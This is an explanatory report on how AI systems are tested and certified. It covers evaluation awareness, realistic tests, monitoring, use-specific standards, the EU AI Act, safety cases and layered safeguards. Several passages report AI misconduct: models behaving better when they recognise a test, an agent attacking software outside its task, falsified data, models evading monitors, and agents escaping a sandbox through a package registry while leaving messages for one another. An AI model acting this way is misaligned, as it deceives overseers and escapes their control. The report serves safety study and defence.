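Instead of asking a model whether it recognises a test, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models separate the two kinds of prompt better. A probe shows that the difference is present in the model's activity, but the model may never use it.

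Models sometimes say that they think they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers this, as Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found such remarks in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings. These rates count only what the models wrote down, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

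### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may notice a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore distinguishes metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from oversight gaming, in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another model reads the first model's written reasoning to decide which of the two has occurred. OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot show that the reasoning caused the behaviour, since a model can mention a test and then act for unrelated reasons.

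Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment. Astra attacked software projects outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute points out that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

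Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives examples of a model behaving well and behaving badly when it appeared to recognise a test. Researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In one long simulated conversation, the model behaved well throughout while supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other cases, the descriptions indicated that the model took the environment to be fake and the situation to be a test, but it still took an unauthorised action. Monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning, and all the activity came from an early version of the model. The examples show that both patterns occur, but not how often.

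The card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, does give a rate. A judge model concluded that internal signs of test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the card gives little indication of whether test awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

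A direct way to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test is to change the clue and keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without it. The line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 53% and 57%.

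A drop of 27 percentage points from one sentence is large, but it comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Both versions were tests, and the model may have recognised this even without the sentence. The experiment measures the effect of announcing a test, which could be larger or smaller than the difference in behaviour between a test and real use.

Even a large improvement is hard to interpret when no one has measured how recognising a test affects a system's behaviour. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be far more honest or just better at spotting the test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra often mentioned being tested and the testing lasted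 only three days.

### More realistic tests

Making tests look more like real use gives the system fewer clues that it is being tested. In the grid world, the tester would remove some guardrails. For chatbots, replaying real conversations comes close to real use, and in OpenAI's study GPT-5.2 flagged about the same share of replays as tests as it did real conversations. That finding covers only the clues GPT-5.2 used when asked, and a later model might find others.

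A system might recognise a replayed conversation as a test from the style of the old model, whose answers remain in the earlier part. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, and ratings still varied with the model that had originally taken part.

Some differences between tests and use are harmless. Suppose half of all test conversations contain an attempt at refund fraud, compared with 1 in 10,000 real ones. Such an attempt is strong evidence of a test, but a chatbot that becomes careful whenever it sees one will also be careful with real fraudsters. The dangerous clues are those that distinguish a tester's attempt from a fraudster's. The bound counts both kinds of clue, so a test with a high I can still be useful.

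Tests are hardest to make realistic where a failure would do the most damage. The UK institute could not let Astra attack real software projects, so other language models simulated every response from the outside world. A mistake in any of those responses could reveal to Astra that it was in a simulation.

### Evidence from inside the model

The theorem applies to evaluators who see only inputs and actions. Santos-Grueiro proposes also recording the model's internal activity, which can distinguish two systems that give the same answers for different reasons. For example, someone studying the lava-crossing agents could check whether they calculate guardrail density and whether the result affects which path they choose.

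Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a model's internal representation of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which doing so changed the model's safety-related behaviour. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress that representation, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. This inference assumes that the researchers found the representation the model uses, and that suppressing it did not damage anything else.

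The theorem's proof still applies when testers record internal activity as well as outputs, if two systems match on both throughout the tests. This could happen if the part of a network responsible for a failure stays inactive until real use. Finding that part would require analysing the weights or activating it by some other means. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can provide a guarantee.

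### Monitoring after release

Monitoring real use avoids the need to infer how a model behaves in use from how it behaves in tests. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended monitoring to all outside use in which the model works with tools. Monitoring all use could also make a model behave well everywhere, if it behaves well whenever it expects to be watched and expects the monitoring to work.

The monitor still has to recognise misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If a monitor records no failures, it may simply have missed them.

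Monitoring also finds most failures only after they happen, so it suits uses where people can undo the damage. For example, a shop can often recover a refund its chatbot should not have paid, but it cannot take back a customer's record once a stranger has read it.

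## Setting standards for a particular use

How much testing a system needs depends on how serious a failure would be, which depends on where people use the system. A shop can tolerate a model that gets some letters wrong if an employee reads every letter before posting it, but a hospital can't tolerate the same rate of mistakes in summaries that doctors rely on in an emergency. A local standard therefore sets a test requirement and a pass mark for one stated setting.

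### One model in two settings

Suppose the model behind the shop's customer-service chatbot also drafts the shop's letters, and a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes. Each organisation writes its own standard.

| Part of the standard | Drafting letters | Summarising patient notes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and users | Shop staff, who check and sign every letter | Emergency doctors, who often have no time to read the full notes |
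| Excluded uses | Letters about legal disputes | Children's notes, and advice on treatment |
| Specification | Every fact matches the customer's order | The summary includes every allergy, current medicine and diagnosis, and nothing false |
| Cost of each kind of error | A wrong fact takes an hour to sort out, a missing one ten minutes | A missing allergy can kill, while a wrong occupation rarely matters |
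| Pass mark | Errors in at most 3% of drafts | Errors in at most 1 in 1,000 summaries |
| Sampling method | Random requests from the past three months | Random emergency admissions from the past year |
| What ends its validity | A new model, or staff who stop checking | A new model, new instructions or a new record system |

The pass marks depend on the consequences of errors. A draft saves the shop's staff ten minutes, and an error takes at most an hour to sort out. Even if staff missed every error, a 3% error rate would take up less than two minutes per letter on average, so the shop would still save time. The hospital produces 20,000 summaries a year, expects one error in 20 to cause serious harm, and will accept one such case a year. It can therefore allow 20 errors a year, or 1 in every 1,000 summaries. It remains open whether the hospital alone should make that choice for its patients.

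Each organisation then tests the model on 1,000 documents from its own sample and finds errors in ten. With 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 1.7%, so the model passes for letters. It fails for patient notes, because a model that met the hospital's standard would have less than a one in a million chance of making that many errors. At an error rate of 1%, the hospital would expect ten patients a year to be seriously harmed.

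Even if all 1,000 summaries had been free of errors, the hospital could only have concluded, by the rule of three, that the error rate was below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. To meet its limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 summaries without an error.

A single score can also hide which errors the model makes. A model scores 99% if ten of its 1,000 summaries leave out an allergy, and also if ten get the patient's occupation wrong. The hospital could allow far fewer missing allergies, but a model can avoid leaving anything out by copying the notes in full, so the standard would also have to limit the length of the summaries.

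### Where a self-driving car may drive

Engineers of self-driving cars already restrict their safety claims to stated conditions, which they call the operational design domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives road layout, speed limits and weather as examples. A company might limit its cars to the mapped streets of one city, at up to 50 kilometres an hour and never in snow. It would not need to test them on icy mountain roads, but a perfect record in the city would be no evidence that they could cope with such roads.

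A car can also help enforce these limits by using its map and sensors to detect that it is about to leave the domain, then stopping or handing control to a driver. A language model has no equally reliable way to detect that someone has pasted a child's notes into a tool for adults.

McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that works in either a care home or a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

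The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, allows engineers to analyse a component separately from any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice. For example, a car could have a flat electric motor for each wheel, or one for the rear axle and two for the front wheels, or motors only at the back. Analysing every possible arrangement is harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

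For models that learn from data, the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario in the defined environment. The evidence can come from tests or analysis of the model, and the test data must be separate from the training data. The guidance acknowledges that engineers find it hard to check their assumptions about the environment. A list of scenarios also doesn't show how often each one occurs, so passing a test in every scenario doesn't establish a failure rate.

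### An audit built on random samples

To estimate a failure rate, testers need a setting from which they can draw random samples. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, illustrate this with a knife "trained" on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife squashes bent cucumbers and fails on one variety of apple. "For cutting vegetables" is too vague a purpose to test, but a tester could estimate how often the knife fails while someone prepares a meal in a private European kitchen. The rate in a restaurant would probably be different.

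*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) proposes three requirements: a definition of the application domain that allows random sampling, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples. TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, uses these as the core of its audit catalogue for AI, which the paper also describes.

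The catalogue's definition of a domain covers how the inputs arise, the technical conditions they must meet and how to sample them. Schweighofer and colleagues show why the sampling matters, using the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts. In production, 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If the system is right about 85% of the blue parts and 5% of the red ones, it scores 69% on a random sample of production and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both scores are correct, but a factory that makes only red parts should expect a score of 5%.

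The test must also be large enough to rule out luck. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and the system being tested gets 94 out of 100 right. A system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time. This is above the usual limit of 5%, so the auditors would not pass the tested system. If it got 188 out of 200 right, also 94%, the figure would fall to 3.2%, which is below the limit.

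A test can easily lose its independence by accident. One research team trained a model to detect pneumonia on 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, holding back a random fifth of the images for checking. Many patients had images in both groups, so the model could do well by recognising the patient. When the team later kept each patient's images together, the model's results got worse. A public test set has a similar weakness because developers who know what it contains can learn from it, even unintentionally.

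The company's auditors have also found systems that developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to sell across Europe. A written definition of the domain makes such a gap visible, although people may interpret the wording differently. The catalogue deals with this by using the meaning an average informed user would understand, much as courts do with product labels.

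Outsiders can't easily check or copy the method. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) points out that TÜV Austria had not published the catalogue behind its first white paper, so other auditors could not use it. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) introduced that version in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, and it covered only low-risk uses of models that learn from labelled examples. The 2025 edition covers more, but it leaves models without a specific purpose to future work.

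### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act also starts from the use of a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The Act defines performance as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing credit.

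The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the hospital's standard excludes children's notes, for example, the provider should still expect a hurried doctor to paste them in sometimes. A later change not planned for in the original assessment counts as a substantial modification if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

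These definitions correspond to several parts of a local standard, but they don't include a distribution to sample from or a numerical pass mark. Nessler and colleagues criticised the 2023 draft of the Act for requiring extensive documentation without setting any testable level of quality. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the technical details, but they have missed two deadlines.

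The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality. The delay in the other standards is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as sorting job applications, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

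General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because tools such as ChatGPT have no single purpose. The idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) explains. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user defines the purpose by choosing what to do with the system. The Act's definition counts against that view because it refers to the use "intended by the provider".

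Under the draft guidelines, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding certain uses, without changing how the model behaves. Responsibility may then pass to its customers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* considers a company that uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applicants although Microsoft has forbidden that use. The company might become the legal provider of a high-risk system without realising it. It could count Copilot's errors on a sample of the applications it receives, but it could not inspect or retrain the model.

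### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most questions about an AI model's safety have no answer unless a context is specified. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, and a genuine email from a colleague might use the same words. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

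A model would have to refuse to write emails to be sure of never helping with phishing. Testing it on more prompts wouldn't solve this, because whether a reply is a violation depends on something outside the prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as scanners that check incoming email.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they consider it weaker for problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that developers should train models to refuse requests for them. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, they and O'Keefe disagree about how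 many harms depend, as phishing does, on how the output is used.

The strongest reason to test the model itself is that some abilities are dangerous in many settings. Google DeepMind, for example, has set thresholds for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help or enabling non-experts to develop biological weapons. If a model reaches one of these thresholds, the developer has to protect its weights from theft, even if every customer only wants help writing letters. A thief would ignore a list of excluded uses, and so would some people who download a model whose weights are public.

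Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about pathogens is already online and that the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work. But their judgement about how much models can add could change as models get better at guiding people through that work. Narayanan and Kapoor also want testers to keep looking for dangerous new abilities, so that others have time to prepare defences.

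A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test environment, so no standard for letters or patient notes would have applied to them. The test environment still mattered, because the agents needed its one link to the internet to escape.

A flaw in one model can also affect every product built on it at the same time, which engineers call a common cause failure. A shop that only counts errors in its own letters will not see how widespread the problem is. But tests of the model alone can show that it can do something harmful, not how often it will do so in a particular hospital.

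The EU AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, but El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the Act gives little guidance on what this involves.

### Whether local results add up

Suppose the model has passed a separate standard in each of many settings. For a property of single inputs, proofs about separate regions of the input space can be combined. If regions R₁ to Rₖ together cover the whole space, and someone has proved for each that no input in it causes a violation, then no input causes one, because every input lies in at least one of those regions.

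Standards for particular uses are hard to combine into one for all inputs, because together they would have to cover everything people could give the model. Letters and patient notes are a tiny part of that, and a conversation that begins as a letter and ends with a question about medicine fits neither category. Even if the standards covered every input, a property that compares inputs could hold within each set of inputs but fail across them. For example, the shop's chatbot might treat all English-speaking customers equally and all Welsh-speaking customers equally, yet give refunds more readily in English.

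Failure rates add up as a weighted sum. If setting i accounts for a share wᵢ of all use and has a failure rate of at most uᵢ, and the settings don't overlap, then

overall failure rate ≤ w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ.

For a setting that nobody has tested, u is 1, because every use could fail. Suppose 10,000 tests without a failure cover settings that make up 98% of use, and nobody has tested the other 2%. The overall limit is

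0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0203,

or about 2%. The true rate may be far lower, but even a billion more tests of the 98% would not bring the limit below 2%. By contrast, 300 clean tests of the neglected 2% would bring it down to about 6 in 10,000. (This uses 97.5% confidence for each part, so that both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence.)

Forbidding the other 2% in the instructions doesn't remove it from the sum, because some people will ignore the ban. A filter that blocked 95% of the forbidden requests would reduce their share of use to about 0.1%. The overall limit would then be about 1.3 in 1,000, even if the model failed on every request that got through.

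Adding up many separate limits gives a needlessly high total. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 clean tests in each of ten equally common settings. Each setting has a limit of 3 in 1,000, and so does the weighted sum. But the 10,000 tests together match the proportions of actual use, so the developer can treat them as one sample with a limit of 3 in 10,000. The sum is ten times higher because it allows for all ten settings being at their limits at once. If they were, the chance of every test in all ten settings being clean would be about one in 10 trillion.

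The lower limit applies only to the average over all ten settings. If the hospital is one of them, its failure rate could still be close to 3 in 1,000, which is above its pass mark, so the hospital still needs its own standard.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

A second hospital might want to rely on the first one's test results. Suppose both hospitals use the same model, instructions and record system, and the model has the same error rate on any given kind of note at both. If no kind of note is more than k times as common at the second hospital as at the first, the second hospital's overall error rate is at most k times the first's.

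Knowing the error rate for each kind of note allows a more precise calculation. Suppose the model makes errors in 4 in 1,000 summaries of intensive-care notes and 0.5 in 1,000 of all others. Intensive-care notes make up 10% of the total at the first hospital, so its overall rate is 0.85 in 1,000, which meets the pass mark. At the second hospital they make up half, which is five times the share. Under the general rule, the second hospital's rate could be as high as 4.25 in 1,000. Recalculating with the new shares requires no new tests and gives 2.25 in 1,000, so the second hospital should not use the model under the same standard.

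Schweighofer and colleagues give another limit, for cases where nobody can easily measure errors in the new setting. If p and q are the old and new distributions of inputs, then

|error under p − error under q| ≤ d(p, q),

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of inputs. If 2% of a factory's parts change to a new colour, the scratch detector's error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points. That is useful for a system with an error rate of 10%. For the hospital, whose limit is 0.1%, the same shift could raise the error rate to 21 times what the standard allows. The formula also assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, which would no longer be true if the factory began to accept shallow scratches.

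Settings that look alike can give different results. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which two apparently equivalent versions of a task changed both how well standard learning algorithms scored and which of them did best. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best model at a similar hospital will be the best for its own notes.

| What changes | What can carry over | What needs new tests |
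|---|---|---|
| How common each kind of input is | The error rate for each kind | Nothing, if those rates are precise enough to recalculate the total |
| A new kind of input appears | Results for the old kinds | The new kind |
| Errors become more costly | The error rates | Nothing, unless the stricter pass mark needs a larger sample |
| Users gain a reason to attack | Rates for ordinary use | Deliberate attacks |
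| New instructions or tools | Proofs about code that has not changed | The behaviour of the whole system |
| A new model | The domain, pass mark and sampling method | All the behaviour that the old tests covered |

Testing each new version of the model gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck, just as starting again after each fix does. Schweighofer and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to test the versions in order of release, each with a 5% chance of passing a bad one, and stop certifying after the first failure. No bad version can then pass unless the earliest bad one does, so the total risk of certifying a bad version stays at 5% however many updates there are.

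Ending certification for good after one failure is harsh. The fallback procedure instead divides the 5% between versions in advance, for example 3% for the first and 1% for each of the next two. If a version passes, its whole allowance is added to the next version's, but if it fails, that allowance is lost. So if the first version fails, the second must pass a test with an error chance of only 1%. To meet its mark of 1 in 1,000 at that level, the hospital would need about 4,600 summaries without an error instead of 3,000.

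## What a safety claim can say

A test result only helps other people if someone states accurately what it means. Suppose a model has met the first hospital's standard by producing 3,000 summaries without an error, and a manager wants to announce that the model is safe. That claim would cover every version of the model, every use and every kind of harm, although the evidence is only about one version doing one job.

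The manager can revise the sentence one part at a time to fit the evidence. Developers update models, so the manager names the version and its instructions. The doctors tested only summaries of adults' notes, so the manager adds that setting. "Safe" could still mean almost anything, so the manager replaces it with the specification. The sentence then reads: "When summarising the notes of adult emergency patients at this hospital, Version 4.1, with our November instructions, lists every allergy, current medicine and diagnosis, and adds nothing false."

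This wording is clearer, but it promises that no summary will ever contain an error, which 3,000 tests can't show. By the rule of three, they support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The manager then adds the assumptions behind that figure, the uses it excludes and the date on which it expires. The four words have become a paragraph:

> Version 4.1 of the model, with the hospital's instructions of November 2026, makes an error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries of adult emergency patients' notes, with 95% confidence. An error is a missing allergy, current medicine or diagnosis, or any false statement. The figure assumes that new notes resemble last year's, that the doctors who checked the test summaries missed no errors, and that the model works the same way in tests and in use. The claim does not cover children's notes, advice on treatment or attempts to mislead the model.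 It expires on 30 November 2027, or earlier if the model, the instructions or the record system changes.

"95% confidence" means that a model that just misses the standard would have only a 5% chance of passing the test. If the hospital tested 100 such models, about five would pass. Readers often misread the phrase as a 95% chance that the model meets the standard.

Other kinds of evidence limit the wording in other ways.

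| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| One leak that testers can reproduce | The chatbot can leak customers' data | The chatbot often leaks customers' data |
| Three experts attack the chatbot for two weeks without success | Three experts found no way in during two weeks | Nobody can make the chatbot leak |
| A proof about the program that fetches records | The program never fetches another customer's record, if the proof's assumptions hold | The chatbot never reveals private information |
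| Fewer violations than the old model on the same conversations | The new model broke the rules less often on those conversations | The new model rarely breaks the rules |

### Agarwal's three requirements

Agarwal asks anyone making a safety claim to state three things. The first is the property that the method gives up, whether soundness, completeness or tractability. The second is the guarantee that remains, including the inputs, the specification and the probability ε of passing a bad system. The third is what falls outside the guarantee. Agarwal calls these "the minimum content of an engineering safety argument".

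OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal, who uses this as an example, accepts the figure for OpenAI's internal test prompts, but it puts no limit on what the model does with other prompts. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how common such content was. Falls from 10% to 1.8% and from 0.1% to 0.018% are both 82% reductions.

Readers learn more from a description of which inputs were tested than from the name of the property a result lacks. Agarwal says the GPT-4 figure lacks soundness and Google's report of top safety benchmark scores for Gemini Ultra lacks completeness. But both results come from a finite set of prompts, so neither establishes how the model behaves on any other prompt.

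The hospital's manager could meet all three requirements without naming a version or an expiry date. The requirements also omit the assumptions that connect tests to real use, such as the assumption that a judge will notice errors. They don't cover how often each kind of input occurs either, although the failure rate depends on it.

Agarwal's list also doesn't cover whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A claim can be precise, correct and fully scoped even if the system it describes is too risky for anyone to use.

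### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases to argue that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models. The developer usually writes the case, which sets out its scope, objectives, arguments and evidence.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy. A claim about the whole system rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on still smaller ones or on evidence such as measurements and experiments. At every step, an argument explains why the lower level supports the upper one. Bloomfield and Rushby also want critics to challenge the case. A strong case should be indefeasible, meaning that no realistic new information would overturn it.

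A short case for the shop's chatbot might start with the claim that "Version 7 is acceptably safe for answering customers' questions about their orders and refunds until 30 June 2027." Three smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never receives another customer's record | A machine-checked proof about the program that fetches records | The model cannot reveal data it has never seen | The wrong person may be logged in, or the training data may contain customer records |
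| Fewer than 4 in 10,000 refund answers are wrong, with 95% confidence | 10,000 randomly chosen past questions, with no wrong answers found | The rule of three gives 3 in 10,000, or 4 in 10,000 if the judge finds only three quarters of wrong answers | Customers may ask new kinds of question, or the judge may miss one kind of error entirely |
| If the error rate rises to 1 in 100, staff will probably notice within a day | Staff check 300 random answers a day | At that rate, all 300 would be right on only 5% of days | Staff may misread the refund rules in the same way as the chatbot |

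Monitoring makes up for some of the doubt about the tests because it limits how long an error can continue. If the chatbot gives 20,000 refund answers a day and 1 in 100 is wrong, about 200 customers get bad advice on the first day. At £30 each, the shop can afford to honour all the mistaken promises. Leaks can't be undone, so monitoring would help far less with them, which is a good reason to use a proof for leaks and tests for refunds.

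The case still has a gap, because the three claims support the main one only if leaks and wrong refund advice are the only serious harms the chatbot can cause. Engineers look for other harms by going through a list of words and asking, for example, what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need additions such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". None of the three claims covers offensive output, so the shop needs to add a fourth claim or openly admit that it has not dealt with this harm.

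Even a complete list of faulty parts can miss failures that happen when every part works as intended. Suppose the chatbot correctly offers a customer a replacement, and the payment program correctly refunds the returned item. If nobody has connected the two, the customer gets both. Bloomfield and Rushby blame unexpected interactions like this for many of the worst recent accidents in complex systems.

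### Stating the doubt that remains

An assessor can put a number on each doubt. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the proof's assumptions are wrong, a 5% chance that the error rate is above the stated limit and a 10% chance that the list of harms is incomplete. The chance that at least one of these is true is at most 16%, whether or not the doubts are independent. The assessor can therefore be at least 84% confident that all three parts of the case hold.

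Doubt about the argument can matter more than the failure rate it arrives at. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the argument is right, and u the highest failure rate it allows. If the argument is wrong, the system might fail every time, so

probability that the next use fails ≤ cu + (1 − c).

If a safety case claims a failure rate of one in a million and the assessor has 99% confidence in its argument, the case supports a failure probability of only about 1 in 100, because the system could always fail if the argument is wrong. The system may well be much safer than that, but the case doesn't show it. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a billion would hardly change the result, so the assessor needs better reasons to trust the argument before the case can support a much lower figure.

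Good reasons to believe a system has no faults can also let tests support longer predictions. With no other evidence, n hours without a failure give about even odds of another n. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that an assessor who is already 95% confident that the system has no faults can expect another 10n hours without failure.

A safety claim that initially covers only a short period can therefore be extended over time. An aircraft type may need to avoid catastrophic failure for a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft in service in the first year may fly only 100,000. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year, and each year of safe flying then supports a claim about the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to this method when it relies on tests and experience alone. The method also exposes the first passengers to more risk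 than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby accept only because the risk must be tolerable from the start.

The method depends on the 95% figure. Engineers reach such a figure by understanding how a system works and checking its design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible at present for systems that learn from data. The hospital can still renew its claim every year, but it can't use the tenfold multiplier.

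### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists four: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. Every slice has holes, but a danger gets through the stack only where the holes line up.

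It is tempting to multiply the failure rates. If two systems each fail at most once in 10,000 demands, multiplying suggests that both fail together at most once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby use this example to warn against the step, which is valid only if the two fail independently. They see no feasible way to confirm that, and no strong reason to believe it, because some situations are hard for any system. The correct rule is

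P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

Suppose the shop's chatbot grants 1 in 100 improper refund requests, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. But suppose 90% of the requests are crude, and each safeguard fails on only 0.1% of those, while 10% are skilful, and each fails on 9.1% of those. Each safeguard still has an overall failure rate of 1%. Even if the two fail independently among requests of the same kind, the share that gets past both is

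0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² ≈ 0.00083,

which is more than eight times the product. If both safeguards fail on exactly the same requests, 1 in 100 gets through and the filter adds nothing. Fraudsters push the rate towards this worst case, because they keep the tricks that work and share them.

The shop can measure the overlap by running the filter on requests that have already fooled the chatbot. In the example, the filter would miss about 8 in 100 of those, instead of the 1 in 100 expected if the two failed independently. This method is impractical for very rare failures. A tester would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure to show directly that two safeguards fail together less than once in 100 million demands.

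Two safeguards can also fail at once because of a single weak component. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, they got around both restrictions through the same package registry, escaping through it and leaving files there as messages to other agents.

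On 20 September, another OpenAI agent in training found a flaw in the service that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers. Separate layers are less likely to fail together, but engineers can overlook the same weakness in both even if they build them independently.

### Simpler parts around the model

If nobody can establish that a large model is reliable enough, engineers can try to make safety depend less on its reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the model with guards, which are simpler programs that check each action and step in if it breaks a rule. Engineers can examine a guard's design using ordinary methods, and sometimes prove it correct, so the safety case needs only weak assumptions about the AI.

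The clearest example is a drone that an AI flies within a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave the block. The claim that the drone stays inside therefore depends on two systems that engineers know how to check, not on how the AI behaves. Designers can also change the task to make such a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

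The shop could similarly limit refunds with a few lines of code that reject any payment that exceeds the purchase price or is for an order already refunded. A fraudster who fools the chatbot would then gain at most the purchase price of each order, and the shop wouldn't have to know how often people can trick the chatbot.

Guards are harder to build when they have to interpret their surroundings. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have checked the car's actions against the same wrong predictions.

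A simple emergency brake avoids some of this difficulty but covers fewer kinds of accident. Researchers needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents by human drivers, and many of those accidents were not forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A sensitive brake can also stop the car when there is no danger, so the main system has to avoid good manoeuvres that might trigger it.

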